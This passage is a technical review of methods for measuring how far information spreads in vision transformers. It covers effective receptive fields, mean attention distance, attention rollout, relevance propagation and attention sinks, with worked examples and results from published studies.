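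In their simulations, Luo and colleagues measured the effective field as the square root of the number of pixels above 4.55 per cent of the central value. This rule is sensible for a Gaussian, because the pixels above the threshold hold 95.45 per cent of the influence. By the same rule, 20 uniform convolutional layers and the uniform-attention layer both have an effective field of about 16 pixels. For the attention layer, however, the pixels above the threshold hold only half of the influence, and the rest comes from all over the image.

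The variance and the weighted distance each combine the peak and the background into one number. A value of 2.7 patches could come from a map with a peak and a flat background, or from a token that draws everything from patches two or three positions away. For a map with a peak and a flat background, the share of influence from outside the token's own patch is easier to interpret, ideally alongside a curve showing how influence falls off with distance.

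Colour scales cause the same difficulty visually. On a linear scale, the background of the uniform-attention layer is at 0.5 per cent of full brightness and looks black. On a logarithmic scale covering three powers of ten, it is about a quarter of the way up the scale and plainly visible. Squaring the gradients would make the background fainter instead. The ratio between the centre patch and any other patch would rise to almost 39,000 to 1, and the combined share of all the other patches would fall from half to 0.5 per cent.

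### Maps of trained vision transformers

In Kim and colleagues' maps of ViT-Base, the central patch stands out and the rest of the image contributes a little. Nearby patches contribute more than distant ones, and this ordering depends on trained position information. Kim and colleagues conclude that each token mainly represents its own patch, combined with some global information.

The same pattern appeared with patches 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide. Comparing the brightness of the centre across these maps would be misleading, because smaller patches make the rest of the image look fainter even if its total influence is unchanged. A 224-pixel image has 49, 196 or 784 patches at these sizes. In the uniform-attention layer, the centre patch would have 50, 197 or 785 times as much weight as any other patch, but the other patches together would still contribute 49 to 50 per cent of the total.

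The field was also more widespread in ViT-Large than in ViT-Base, which has fewer and narrower layers. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to training, because the maps of untrained models did not differ by size. This comparison is weak if they computed those maps from the average of the normalised features, as in their recipe, because the maps would contain only rounding errors when all the learned factors are at their usual starting value. The difference between the trained models does not depend on this comparison, but its cause remains uncertain.

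Changing the training method had less effect than changing the architecture. DeiT, DeiT III and BEiT have almost the same architecture as the original vision transformer but different trained weights, and their maps differed only slightly from its map. The map of CaiT, which adds special layers for the class token, was also similar. XCiT and Swin had wider fields. In discussing this, Kim and colleagues point to the parts of both models that pass information between neighbouring patches. XCiT has a dedicated module for this, and Swin merges patches and shifts its attention windows.

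For Swin, token size offers another explanation. Its three merging steps turn 4×4-pixel patches into tokens that each represent 32×32 pixels in the last stage. The central token's region has four times the area of a 16×16-pixel patch, so the central peak would cover more of the image even if attention contributed nothing.

### Is DeiT's field global?

Papers that introduce new image networks often include a map of DeiT's effective receptive field for comparison. The descriptions already mentioned vary between global, global but centralised, and concentrated around the centre. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Vision Models upon Heat Conduction*, also call DeiT's field global, but call Swin's local. *MFil-Mamba* also treats Swin-T as local.

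These descriptions are compatible if DeiT's map has a sharp peak and a faint background, like that of the uniform-attention layer. "Global" then refers to the background and "centralised" to the peak. Wang and colleagues define the field as the region with "non-negligible influence" but set no threshold, and the example above shows that choosing 1 or 0.5 per cent of the peak can decide whether a field counts as global. A pixel's colour shows only the strength of its influence, and the extent of the field depends on where the coloured pixels are, although *MFil-Mamba* describes its map as though dark green meant local and light green meant global.

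Papers also disagree on whether Swin or DeiT has the wider field. Kim and colleagues found a wider field for Swin, whereas Wang and colleagues and *MFil-Mamba* treat DeiT's as the global one. This disagreement could arise if Swin has a broad central region with little influence beyond it, while DeiT has a narrow peak over a weak background that covers the image. Swin would then look wider when only strong influence is visible, and DeiT would look wider when weak influence is visible as well. Testing this would require computing both models' maps with the same method and reporting how much influence lies at each distance.

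The number of papers that call DeiT global is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Wang and colleagues took their map of DeiT from the paper on VMamba, another image network, so their description and any other based on that map rest on a single measurement.

### Disturbing tokens instead of differentiating

Another way to find out what affects a token is to change part of the input and see whether the token changes. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) did this in *Schema Inference for Interpretable Image Classification*. Their classifier uses tokens from the ninth layer of DeiT as visual words, such as "bird head", so they needed to know how much of the image a token stands for.

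One study measures the effective receptive field (ERF) by picking a random token as the anchor, adding a random vector of length 1 to another token in the input sequence, and measuring how much the anchor's output changes. The ERF is the distance from the anchor to the nearest token whose disturbance changes that output by less than a set threshold, averaged over repeated trials. In the study's maps for the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, averaged over 64 images, most of the larger changes are within 25 pixels of the anchor, on images 224 pixels wide. The study therefore assigns a 50×50-pixel region to each token.

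A radius of 25 pixels is about one and a half patches, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a token mainly represents its own patch. But the maps cover only a 96×96-pixel area around the anchor, 18 per cent of the image, so they cannot show whether more distant pixels have a weak effect.

The definition is also as sensitive to its threshold as an area-based one is. In the uniform-attention layer, disturbing any token other than the anchor changes the anchor's output by 1/196 of the disturbance. With a threshold of 0.01, the nearest neighbour's effect is below the threshold and the ERF is one patch, but with a threshold of 0.005, no token's effect is below it and the ERF is undefined. The definition would also miss a strong influence from further away, because it stops at the nearest token with a small effect.

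For small disturbances, this method and the gradient measure the same thing. If $J$ is the Jacobian from the disturbed token to the anchor, with $d$ features per token, the average squared change over random directions of length 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{a,b} J_{ab}^2$$

Every entry of the Jacobian is squared, so entries with opposite signs cannot cancel, even across features. This is an advantage over averaging the features before backpropagating, including in untrained networks.

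Larger changes to a patch can reveal influence that a gradient does not show. In the earlier example, a head gives one patch a score 10 higher than every other token, and so 99 per cent of the attention. The derivative for any other patch through this head is close to zero. But if we replace one of those other patches with a copy of the high-scoring patch, and the two receive equal scores, each gets about half of the attention. A gradient measures the effect of slightly changing the existing patch, while a replacement also measures the effect of putting something else there. The result therefore depends on the replacement, and an unnatural one, such as a grey square, may affect the output in ways that ordinary images never would.

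The two methods also need different amounts of computation. One backward pass gives the influence of every pixel on one token, while one forward pass with a disturbed token gives that token's influence on all the others. To map the field of a single central token, disturbing each of 196 patches once takes 196 extra forward passes per image, or 12,544 for 64 images, while the gradient takes 64 backward passes. The same forward passes also map every pair of tokens, whereas the gradient needs one backward pass per image for each output token.

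## How does attention add up over several layers?

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema devised for language models, traces the attention weights of all layers back to the input. It uses only the attention tables from one forward pass. In a vision transformer, it produces a table with one row per token, and each row estimates how much of that token comes from each image patch.

### The calculation

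The method first reduces each layer to a single table by averaging the tables of all its heads. The rows of this average, $A^{(l)}$, still add up to 1. The residual connection comes next. If a layer adds an attention-weighted average of the tokens to the tokens themselves, the new tokens are $z + A^{(l)}z = (I + A^{(l)})z$. The rows of $I + A^{(l)}$ add up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide by 2:

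$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A^{(l)}$$

Half of every token now comes from its own previous state and half from attention. Multiplying the tables of all $L$ layers gives the rollout:

$$R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

The first layer is on the right because it acts on the input first. Each entry $R_{ij}$ sums the weights of all paths from input patch $j$ to token $i$ in the last layer. A path passes through one token per layer, and its weight is the product of the table entries along it. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) illustrates this with three tokens and two layers.

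Some papers leave out the division by 2, among them *GMAR* (2025), which proposes a variant of rollout for vision transformers. This makes every entry $2^L$ times as large (4,096 times for 12 layers) but does not change the proportions within a row.

### Three patches in a row

Take an image of three patches in a row and a network that uses the same attention table in every layer:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 & 0\\ 0.125 & 0.75 & 0.125\\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

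After one layer, 0.75 of the first token's content comes from its own patch, 0.25 from the middle patch and none from the third, so the mean distance to its sources is 0.25 patches. In the second layer, the first token takes a quarter of its content from the middle token, which got 0.125 of its own content from the third patch in the first layer. That is the only path from the third patch to the first token, and its weight is 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.031. Two paths lead from the middle patch to the first token, each with weight 0.75 × 0.25, so the middle patch's share is 0.375. The mean distance rises to 0.44 patches.

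The table follows the first token through more layers.

| Layers | From patch 1 | From patch 2 | From patch 3 | Mean distance (patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.375 | 0.031 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 0.438 | 0.070 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.343 | 0.492 | 0.165 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.266 | 0.500 | 0.234 | 0.97 |

The mean rollout distance almost quadruples between layers 1 and 12, even though every layer has the same attention table, with a mean attention distance of 0.5 patches. The increase comes entirely from repeated multiplication, so a rollout profile that widens with depth is not evidence that the later heads are more global.

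Without the identity matrix, the first token would draw 0.125 from the third patch after two layers, four times as much as with it.

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats the entries as capacities of pipes. A path carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so up to 0.125 can flow from the third patch to the first token in two layers, compared with 0.031 under rollout. They put the computation at $L n^2$ steps for rollout and $L^2 n^4$ for flow, with $L$ layers and $n$ tokens. For 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is about half a million steps for rollout and 200 billion for flow.

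In their six-layer language model, both methods matched the effect of blanking out words much better than the last layer's raw attention did. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for raw attention. The improvement did not carry over to a larger pretrained model classifying sentence sentiment, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

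### From rollout rows to a spatial profile

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to show which parts of an image contribute to the CLS token of ViT-L/16, a 24-layer model. They averaged the heads, multiplied the tables of all layers and displayed the CLS row as a map over the image. The bright regions were generally relevant to the class. They do not mention the identity matrix in their short description, and including it would affect how strongly the maps emphasise indirect paths.

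A patch token's row can be used to measure distance because the token has a position in the image, which the CLS token lacks. Arranging the row's 196 patch entries on the 14×14 grid gives a map around the token's own patch. Averaging the distances from that patch to each patch, weighted by these entries, gives the mean rollout distance. Repeating this for the first layer, the first two layers and so on gives a spatial profile across depth.

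Abnar and Zuidema also describe a version of rollout for single heads, which multiplies one head's table by the rollout of all the layers below. A late head can then have a long rollout distance even if it attends only to the next patch.

The CLS token should stay in the tables until the multiplication is finished, because patches can exchange information through it. Suppose every patch gives 10 per cent of its attention to CLS in layer 2, and CLS spreads its attention evenly over the patches in layer 1. After halving, these steps have weights of 0.05 and 0.5, so 2.5 per cent of each patch's row comes from the whole image through CLS. Removing CLS first would delete this path. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, notes that, in general, deleting tokens and rescaling the remaining rows creates a different process, whose results need not hold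 for the full set of tokens.

Unlike mean attention distance, attention rollout depends on whether one averages over images before or after calculating it, because it is a product of attention tables. To describe typical behaviour, it is safer to calculate the rollout for each image and then average the results.

### Local heads as steps of a random walk

Rollout can also be read as a random walk that starts at the query token in the last layer and moves down towards the input. At every layer, the walk stays at the same patch with probability one half and otherwise moves to a patch chosen according to the attention weights. The rollout entry $R_{ij}$ is the probability that a walk from token $i$ ends at patch $j$.

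Suppose each layer's attention has a spread of 1 patch along one axis, as it would if every patch divided its attention between its left and right neighbours. The variance of an attention step is then 1, and the chance of staying put halves it. Ignoring the edges of the image, the variances of $L$ layers add up, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{L/2}$$

For 12 layers, this gives a spread of about 2.4 patches, or 39 pixels with 16-pixel patches. The spread grows with the square root of depth, as it does for stacked convolutions. Uniform attention over a 14×14 grid has a standard deviation of 4.0 patches along each axis, and local heads of this kind would need about 33 layers to match it.

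A few global heads change this estimate considerably. If one head in twelve attends uniformly and the other eleven are local, the walk makes a global jump with probability 1/24 at each layer. Over 12 layers, 40 per cent of walks make at least one global jump and can end almost anywhere in the image. The average attention distance across the heads in each layer would still be only 1.5 patches.

The estimate also assumes that steps in opposite directions are equally likely. Li and colleagues found a head in which most patches attend to the patch directly below. Steps in a consistent direction add up in proportion to depth, so if every layer attended this way, the walk would drift half a patch per layer, or 6 patches in 12 layers, with a spread of only 1.7 patches around that point.

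### The rows become alike

In the three-patch example, the row of the first token approaches (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and so do the other two rows. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, which studies transformers for tables of medical measurements, measures this convergence with the Dobrushin coefficient:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient compares the two most different rows. It equals 0 when all rows are the same and 1 when two rows have no source in common. In the example, it falls from 0.75 after one layer to 0.03 after twelve. When the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row, so the mean rollout distance measures how far a token is from a set of sources that all tokens share. Multiplication alone can produce this convergence, so it does not show that the network has learned anything.

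Rola measured the coefficient on 512 images for DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. For the average rollout, it was 0.093 in the small model and 0.075 in the base model, which have 12 layers each, and 0.0022 in the large model, which has 24. Averaging over images can only lower the coefficient, but Rola also calculated an upper bound for each image from the attention tables of its layers. This bound averaged 0.065 in the large model, so the rows must be similar in most individual images too.

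Other networks can use the large model's final patch tokens to label individual pixels and to estimate how far away each part of a scene is, so the tokens must still differ from one another. If rollout described their content, they would be nearly interchangeable. Rola concludes that the parts of the network that rollout ignores must keep the tokens distinct. This is strong evidence against reading a rollout row as a description of what a patch token contains.

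### What the calculation leaves out

Rollout would describe the mixing exactly in a network whose layers computed $z' = z + \bar A z$, where $\bar A$ is the average attention table. In a real layer, each head $h$ has its own attention table $A^{(h)}$ and its own matrix $W^{(h)}$, which combines its value and output matrices. Rollout weights all heads equally, fixes the residual connection's share at one half, and ignores $W^{(h)}$ and the MLP.

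The fixed share has a large effect over many layers. With 12 layers of uniform attention, each followed by a matrix that multiplies every value by the same number $g$, the original token's share through the residual connections alone is $1/(1+g)^{12}$. This is 0.02 per cent if $g$ is 1, as rollout assumes, but 32 per cent if $g$ is 0.1, even though the attention tables are identical. Rollout's assumption is wrong for DINOv2, which multiplies each layer's updates by learned factors.

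Norm-based analyses correct for some of this by measuring the length of the vector that each token contributes, $A^{(h)}_{ij}\lVert W^{(h)}z_j\rVert$. A patch with an attention weight of 0.8 and a transformed value of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.4. A patch with a weight of only 0.2 but a transformed value of length 3 contributes more, a vector of length 0.6. Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 and later extended it to residual connections and normalisation in language models.

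But lengths cannot show whether two contributions cancel or how the next steps change them. Yang, Liu and Nie (*Beyond Head Importance*, 2026) studied the second question in V-JEPA, a video transformer that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. They removed one head at a time and measured how much the tokens changed, first directly after attention and then after the MLP of the same layer. They compared both changes with the head's importance, defined as the average loss of accuracy when that head was among a random quarter of heads removed. The change directly after attention had almost no relation to importance (a rank correlation of −0.05, where rank 1 is the most important head). After the MLP, the correlation was still weak, at −0.21.

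An MLP cannot move information between patches, but it can strengthen or suppress what attention has brought in. When Yang and colleagues switched off the MLP in a layer, the importance ranking of that layer's heads changed substantially. In another experiment, they removed the more important half of all heads and retrained only the MLPs, which restored part of the lost accuracy.

### Relevance propagation and tests on images

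Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens and cannot tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. It also gives the same map whichever class one asks about. They keep the multiplication through the layers but replace the attention tables:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\left(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot R^{(l,h)}\right)^{+}$$

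$R^{(l,h)}$ now stands for the relevance of each attention weight. To calculate it, the method divides the score of the chosen class among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back through the network. $\nabla A^{(l,h)}$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to each attention weight. The method multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. A head that has no effect on the class score adds nothing to this average, and the identity matrix no longer has a fixed share.

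Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on ViT-Base in two ways. First, they masked 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels in 50,000 ImageNet images and recorded the model's accuracy. Masking the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and masking the least relevant first should preserve it. Second, they compared the maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 images.

| Map | Accuracy score, most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy score, least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background |
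|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5% |
| Relevance, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 78.3% |
| Relevance, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7% |

Multiplying through the layers improved both kinds of map, but it helped the relevance maps much less. Chefer and colleagues attribute most of their method's advantage to combining relevance with gradients.

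Later methods also multiply the attention matrices across layers but weight them differently. *GMAR* uses gradients to weight the heads unequally. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) analyses a method that weights the attention matrices by their positive gradients and then applies ordinary rollout.

In recent tests, plain rollout provides useful information, but other methods do better. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches one by one, both from most to least important and in the opposite order, and measured the difference between the two accuracy scores. On ImageNet, the difference was 0.27 for rollout, 0.34 for relevance propagation and 0.38 for BiCAM, a method whose maps include evidence for and against a class. In two-class tests on VOC photographs, rollout fell to 0.15, while the other two reached 0.40 and 0.46. The gap may be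 wider there because rollout cannot distinguish classes.

The benefit of combining layers also depends on the task. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares full rollout with the last layer's CLS attention in ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. On one inspection task, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.21 for rollout and 0.37 for the last layer. Rollout also beat the last layer on MVTec, a collection of product images with defects, but both did worse than RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes.

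These tests measure how well a map explains a class prediction, so they provide little evidence about whether a patch token's rollout row has the right width. A more direct check is to change one token and record how other tokens respond, as Yang and colleagues did in V-JEPA.

### How far local heads carry a change in a video model

V-JEPA's encoder has 24 layers of 16 heads and divides a video into time slices, each with a 14×14 grid of patches. Yang and colleagues ranked all 384 heads by spatial attention distance, then kept either the 192 most local or the 192 most global. They shifted the central input token by 2 per cent of its length, forwards and backwards along each of four directions in feature space. They divided the difference between the two outcomes by the total size of the shift to get the response of each of the other tokens per unit of input. They averaged the results over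 174 videos.

The measure of reach was the response with only local heads divided by the response with only global heads, taken at the 52 tokens on the border of the grid in the same time slice as the changed token. In the early layers, the global half produced the stronger response at the border. In deeper layers, the local half's response matched and then exceeded it. The change also spread to other time slices, even though most spatially local heads also have a short range in time.

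The random walk makes this plausible. With a spread of 1 patch per layer, 24 layers give a standard deviation of 3.5 patches, so a small share of the walks reaches the border, 6 or 7 patches from the centre. However, the ratio does not separate how far a change spreads from how strongly it is passed on. Responses with only the global heads were weaker overall, so the local half may have overtaken partly because it passes on every change more strongly. Comparing each border response with the response near the centre, under the same condition, would separate the two effects.

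Yang and colleagues also tested how removing heads affected the model's ability to recognise ten classes of action, replacing each removed head's output with its average over videos and positions. Accuracy fell by 34.3 percentage points when they removed the 25 per cent of heads ranked most important, and by 43.6 points when they removed the most spatially local 25 per cent. The two groups have only limited overlap. A likely explanation is that local heads can stand in for one another, so each seems unimportant until many are removed.

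In two other video transformers, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, removing the most local quarter again hurt performance on the action task more than removing the most important quarter. In VideoMAE, the two removals did similar damage. Attention distances in all four models were typically shortest in the middle layers, whereas Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that they increased steadily with depth for images.

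Yang and colleagues then tested whether the local heads' attention must vary from video to video. They averaged each removed head's attention over videos and over all pairs of patches with the same offset in space and time. This produced a fixed kernel, like that of a convolution, which applies the same weights to every video's values. The kernels recovered 56 per cent of the loss for the most local heads and 27 per cent for the most important ones, leaving losses of about 19 and 25 points. For the quarter of heads most local in time, the kernels recovered 75 per cent.

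These accuracies all come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that Yang and colleagues trained separately on the model's output for each condition. The action task has 1,000 videos, 280 of them for testing, so the two losses correspond to 122 and 96 videos. Each accuracy has a sampling error of up to 3 points. The difference between the groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The task also covers only ten classes of action, a small part of what a video model can do.

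A linear probe also measures only what a linear classifier can read from the features, so it may miss information present in other forms. More importantly for reach, Yang and colleagues averaged all output tokens of a video before classifying it. The probe can therefore combine evidence from distant patches even if no attention head has done so. The drop in accuracy shows that the features depend heavily on local heads, but it does not show that the reason is that those heads carry information across the image.

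## Why do the measures give different answers?

The measures can give different results for the same network even when they are calculated correctly. The cause is easiest to see in a network simple enough to solve by hand.

### Twelve layers of uniform attention

Take again the 12 layers in which every token attends equally to all 196 patches. Each layer multiplies what attention brings in by a number $g$, the gain, and adds the result to the token. If $U$ is the table with 1/196 in every entry, one layer computes

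$$z' = (I + gU)\,z$$

Averaging tokens that are already averages changes nothing, so $U^2 = U$. Two layers therefore give $I + (2g + g^2)U$, which is the same as $I + ((1+g)^2 - 1)U$. The pattern continues, and 12 layers give

$$(I + gU)^{12} = I + \big((1+g)^{12} - 1\big)\,U$$

The first term is the token's own patch, which the residual connections carry up, and the second is the average of the whole image. Dividing each row by its sum, $(1+g)^{12}$, gives each patch's share of the influence. The table averages distances over all tokens.

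| Gain $g$ | Share of the token's own patch | Share of each other patch | Mean distance, weighted by influence | Mean attention distance | Own patch's share according to rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88.8% | 0.06% | 0.8 patches | 7.3 patches | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 32.2% | 0.35% | 5.0 patches | 7.3 patches | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 0.49% | 7.0 patches | 7.3 patches | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.51% | 7.3 patches | 7.3 patches | 0.5% |

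A gradient-based effective receptive field (ERF) would recover the shares in the second and third columns. Mean attention distance (MAD) depends only on $U$, so it is the same in every row. Rollout assumes that $g$ is 1, so it is correct only in the last row. At a gain of 0.1, every head is as global as the uniform baseline, but the token's own patch has 93 times as much influence as any other patch.

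The measures also change differently with depth. At a gain of 0.1, a patch's own share falls from 91 per cent after one layer to 57 per cent after six and 32 per cent after twelve. The ERF, like a rollout profile, can therefore widen with depth while MAD stays flat.

Real layers have no single gain, because their heads differ, their attention depends on the image and they contain MLPs. Normalisation also affects the gain, because it rescales the tokens before attention, so the update does not grow when the tokens do. If the tokens become ten times longer and the update stays the same size, the effective gain drops to a tenth.

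### How much the residual connection carries

Raghu and colleagues looked for a counterpart of the gain in a real model, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They divided the length of each token's vector on the residual path by the length of the update that attention or the MLP adds to it. A high ratio means that the layer changes the token little. The ratios were much higher throughout the transformer than in a ResNet-50, which also has residual connections.

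They also found that the CLS token passes through the lower layers almost unchanged while the patch tokens receive large updates, and that this reverses about halfway up the network. In a ViT-B/32, the MLPs produced most of the CLS token's change in the upper half. The directions of the vectors confirm the pattern, since patch tokens point almost the same way after the later layers as before them.

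Heads with long attention distances in high layers may attend to the whole image, but they add comparatively little to the patch tokens. A long distance in these layers therefore doesn't mean that the patch tokens receive much information from far away. The CLS token changes most in these layers, and mean attention distance (MAD) excludes its attention.

The ratio of a token's length to its update's length can be high even when the layer's gain is not small. Suppose the first layer of the simplified network has a gain of 1 and the 196 tokens are unrelated vectors of equal length. Unrelated vectors largely cancel, so their average is only 1/14 as long as a single token, and the ratio is 14. But the other patches account for half of the total derivative. The update is small for this image, although many patches could each change it slightly.

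More direct evidence comes from ERFs that Raghu and colleagues computed for a ViT-B/32, once before each residual addition and once after it. In the simplified network, the output of the last attention step before the addition is

$$gU(I+gU)^{11} = g(1+g)^{11}\,U$$

This is perfectly flat at any gain. The peak at the token's own patch appears only when the layer adds the old token back. Similarly, in the real network, the centre patch dominated the ERFs of the later attention steps only after the addition. In the ResNet-50, the addition made little difference.

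The MLP outputs had a strong centre even before the addition. This is expected because the MLP's input already includes the old content. The maps average only 32 images and come without a numerical summary, so they do not give a value for the gain. They do show that a late attention step can gather information from the whole image while the token it updates still depends strongly on its own patch.

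Raghu and colleagues also trained models without residual connections in one block. The features below that block had little in common with those above it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4 per cent.

### Heavily attended patches with small values

A large attention weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this in BERT, a language model. Its heads give a lot of attention to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. But the more attention that token received, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

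The softmax may explain why some heads attend to tokens whose value vectors are near zero. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has no useful information to add, and weight placed on these tokens barely changes its output.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that heads in vision transformers do this too. A sink is a token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention from many queries. In DINOv2-G, a very large vision transformer, the sinks formed two groups. Those in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them switches the head off. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length, and the head added nearly the same vector to every token, which Fesser and colleagues call "broadcast".

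They then intervened on the sinks and measured the change in the final patch tokens. Setting a switch-off sink's value to zero changed the tokens little. Giving it an ordinary value or blocking attention to it changed them more. Blocking has this effect because the softmax shifts the weight to other patches, whose values are not small. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero changed the tokens substantially, but replacing it with the sink's value from another image changed them much less. Most of what these heads distribute is therefore the same for every image, so a long attention distance to such a sink is poor evidence that the head has moved information about a distant region.

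An attention sink can have a large effect on MAD. Suppose a query gives 90 per cent of its attention to a sink eight patches away and divides the rest evenly among its eight neighbours. Its average distance is 7.3 patches, the same as the baseline for uniform attention. If the sink's value vector is a twentieth as long as the others, weighting each patch by the length of its attention-weighted value vector reduces the average distance to 3.3 patches.

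*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports measurements of sinks in models that process images and text together. In the models with full attention, sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the output vector's length, and removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction. In the Gemma-4 layers that restrict attention to a sliding window, however, the sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction sharply.

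Short vectors can still affect a model's predictions, however. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the small value vectors of attention sinks in language models point in the opposite direction to those of other tokens, and that weakening the sinks made predictions steadily worse. Measuring vector lengths is better than measuring attention weights alone, but only an intervention, such as weakening the sinks, shows whether a contribution matters to the predictions.

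### What a gradient can miss

Gradients take the values and the residual connections into account, but Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) argue in *XAI for Transformers* that a transformer's gradient describes the network only locally and does not reliably identify what contributed to a prediction. They name attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes.

Changing any patch can change the attention weights through that patch's key, and changing the token's own patch can also change them through the query. For example, a head might copy content from the far left of the image only when the token's own patch is red. All the copied content comes from the left, but a gradient map can also be bright at the token's own patch, because changing that patch changes where the head attends.

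Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants during backpropagation, leaving the forward pass unchanged. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) also applies it. Computing an ERF map with and without this remedy would help separate the two kinds of influence. The version with constant weights is not more correct in general, because the real network changes its attention when the input changes.

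Saturation, as in the earlier head that gives one patch 99 per cent of its attention, can make a gradient badly wrong about large changes. Suppose a head divides its attention between two patches, and one leads by 10 in the score. Removing that lead would lower the patch's weight by 0.5, but the gradient implies a fall of only 0.00045, about 1,100 times too small. When the scores are equal, the gradient overestimates the change. It implies that a lead of 10 would raise the weight by 2.5, but the weight can rise by only 0.5.

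Contributions can also cancel. Give the simplified network a gain of −0.1, so that each layer subtracts a tenth of the image's average from every token. The 12 layers now give $I - 0.72\,U$, and every patch except the token's own has a small negative derivative. The attention tables have not changed, but the own patch's share depends heavily on the method:

- Rollout gives 0.5 per cent.
- Adding up the lengths of contributions along every path, with no regard to direction, gives 32 per cent.
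- Absolute gradients, which Raghu and colleagues use, give 58 per cent.
- Setting negative gradients to zero, as Kim and colleagues do, gives 100 per cent.

The true derivative is the same however one summarises it. The path-length figure is too low here because contributions from different layers partly cancel, and the last figure is too high because it discards every other patch.

### Averages over images

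Averaging ERF maps over images can make a selective network look unselective. Averaging attention tables causes the same problem for entropy. Suppose a token draws half of its content from its own patch and half from four patches that show the main object. In any one image, all the influence comes from those five patches. If the object is equally likely to appear anywhere, the averaged map has a peak at the centre and a flat background. The smallest area containing 95 per cent of the influence is then 177 of the 196 patches, the same as for the single layer of uniform attention.

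The remedy is again to compute the area for each image before averaging, which gives 5 patches for the selective network and 177 for the uniform one. Averaging first shows instead which positions matter across a whole set of images.

### Background patches that hold global information

All three measures use a patch token's position to identify where information comes from. This inference becomes doubtful when a token no longer describes its own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found such tokens in the 40-layer giant version of DINOv2. About 2.4 per cent of patch tokens had norms roughly ten times as large as those of the rest. These tokens became distinct around layer 15 and mostly occurred at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

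Darcet and colleagues tested what these high-norm tokens contain by training simple linear models on single tokens. The models located an ordinary token's patch correctly 42 per cent of the time and a high-norm token's patch 23 per cent of the time. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were better for recognising what the whole image showed. On a set of aircraft types, accuracy was 79 per cent from one high-norm token and 17 per cent from one ordinary token. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy was 69 per cent from a high-norm token and 66 per cent from an ordinary one.

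*Vision Transformers Need Registers* proposes that the network recognises patches with little useful detail and reuses their tokens to store global information. The paper tests this by training models with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and the models did as well as before or slightly better on most tasks.

When a query attends to one of these storage tokens, MAD measures the distance to its background patch, although the token may hold information from anywhere in the image. Rollout attributes part of the token's content to the background patch itself, because it assumes that every layer preserves half of each token. A gradient can pass through the storage token to the pixels that supplied its content, so gradient-based measures are less prone to this error.

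The store's location can change MAD even if the head does the same thing. Suppose a query gives 60 per cent of its attention to a store eight patches away and the rest to its neighbours, at an average distance of 1.2 patches. The overall average is 5.3 patches. If the store is instead a register or the CLS token, the calculation excludes it and rescales the remaining weights, so the average falls to 1.2 patches.

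This may also affect profiles across depth. In three large models, two of them versions of DINOv2, Fesser and colleagues found that the main sink is CLS in early layers and patch tokens in deeper ones. In such a network, MAD can rise with depth simply because the sink moves from CLS, which the calculation leaves out, to patch tokens, which it includes. Nobody has established how much of the rise in the published profiles comes from this shift.

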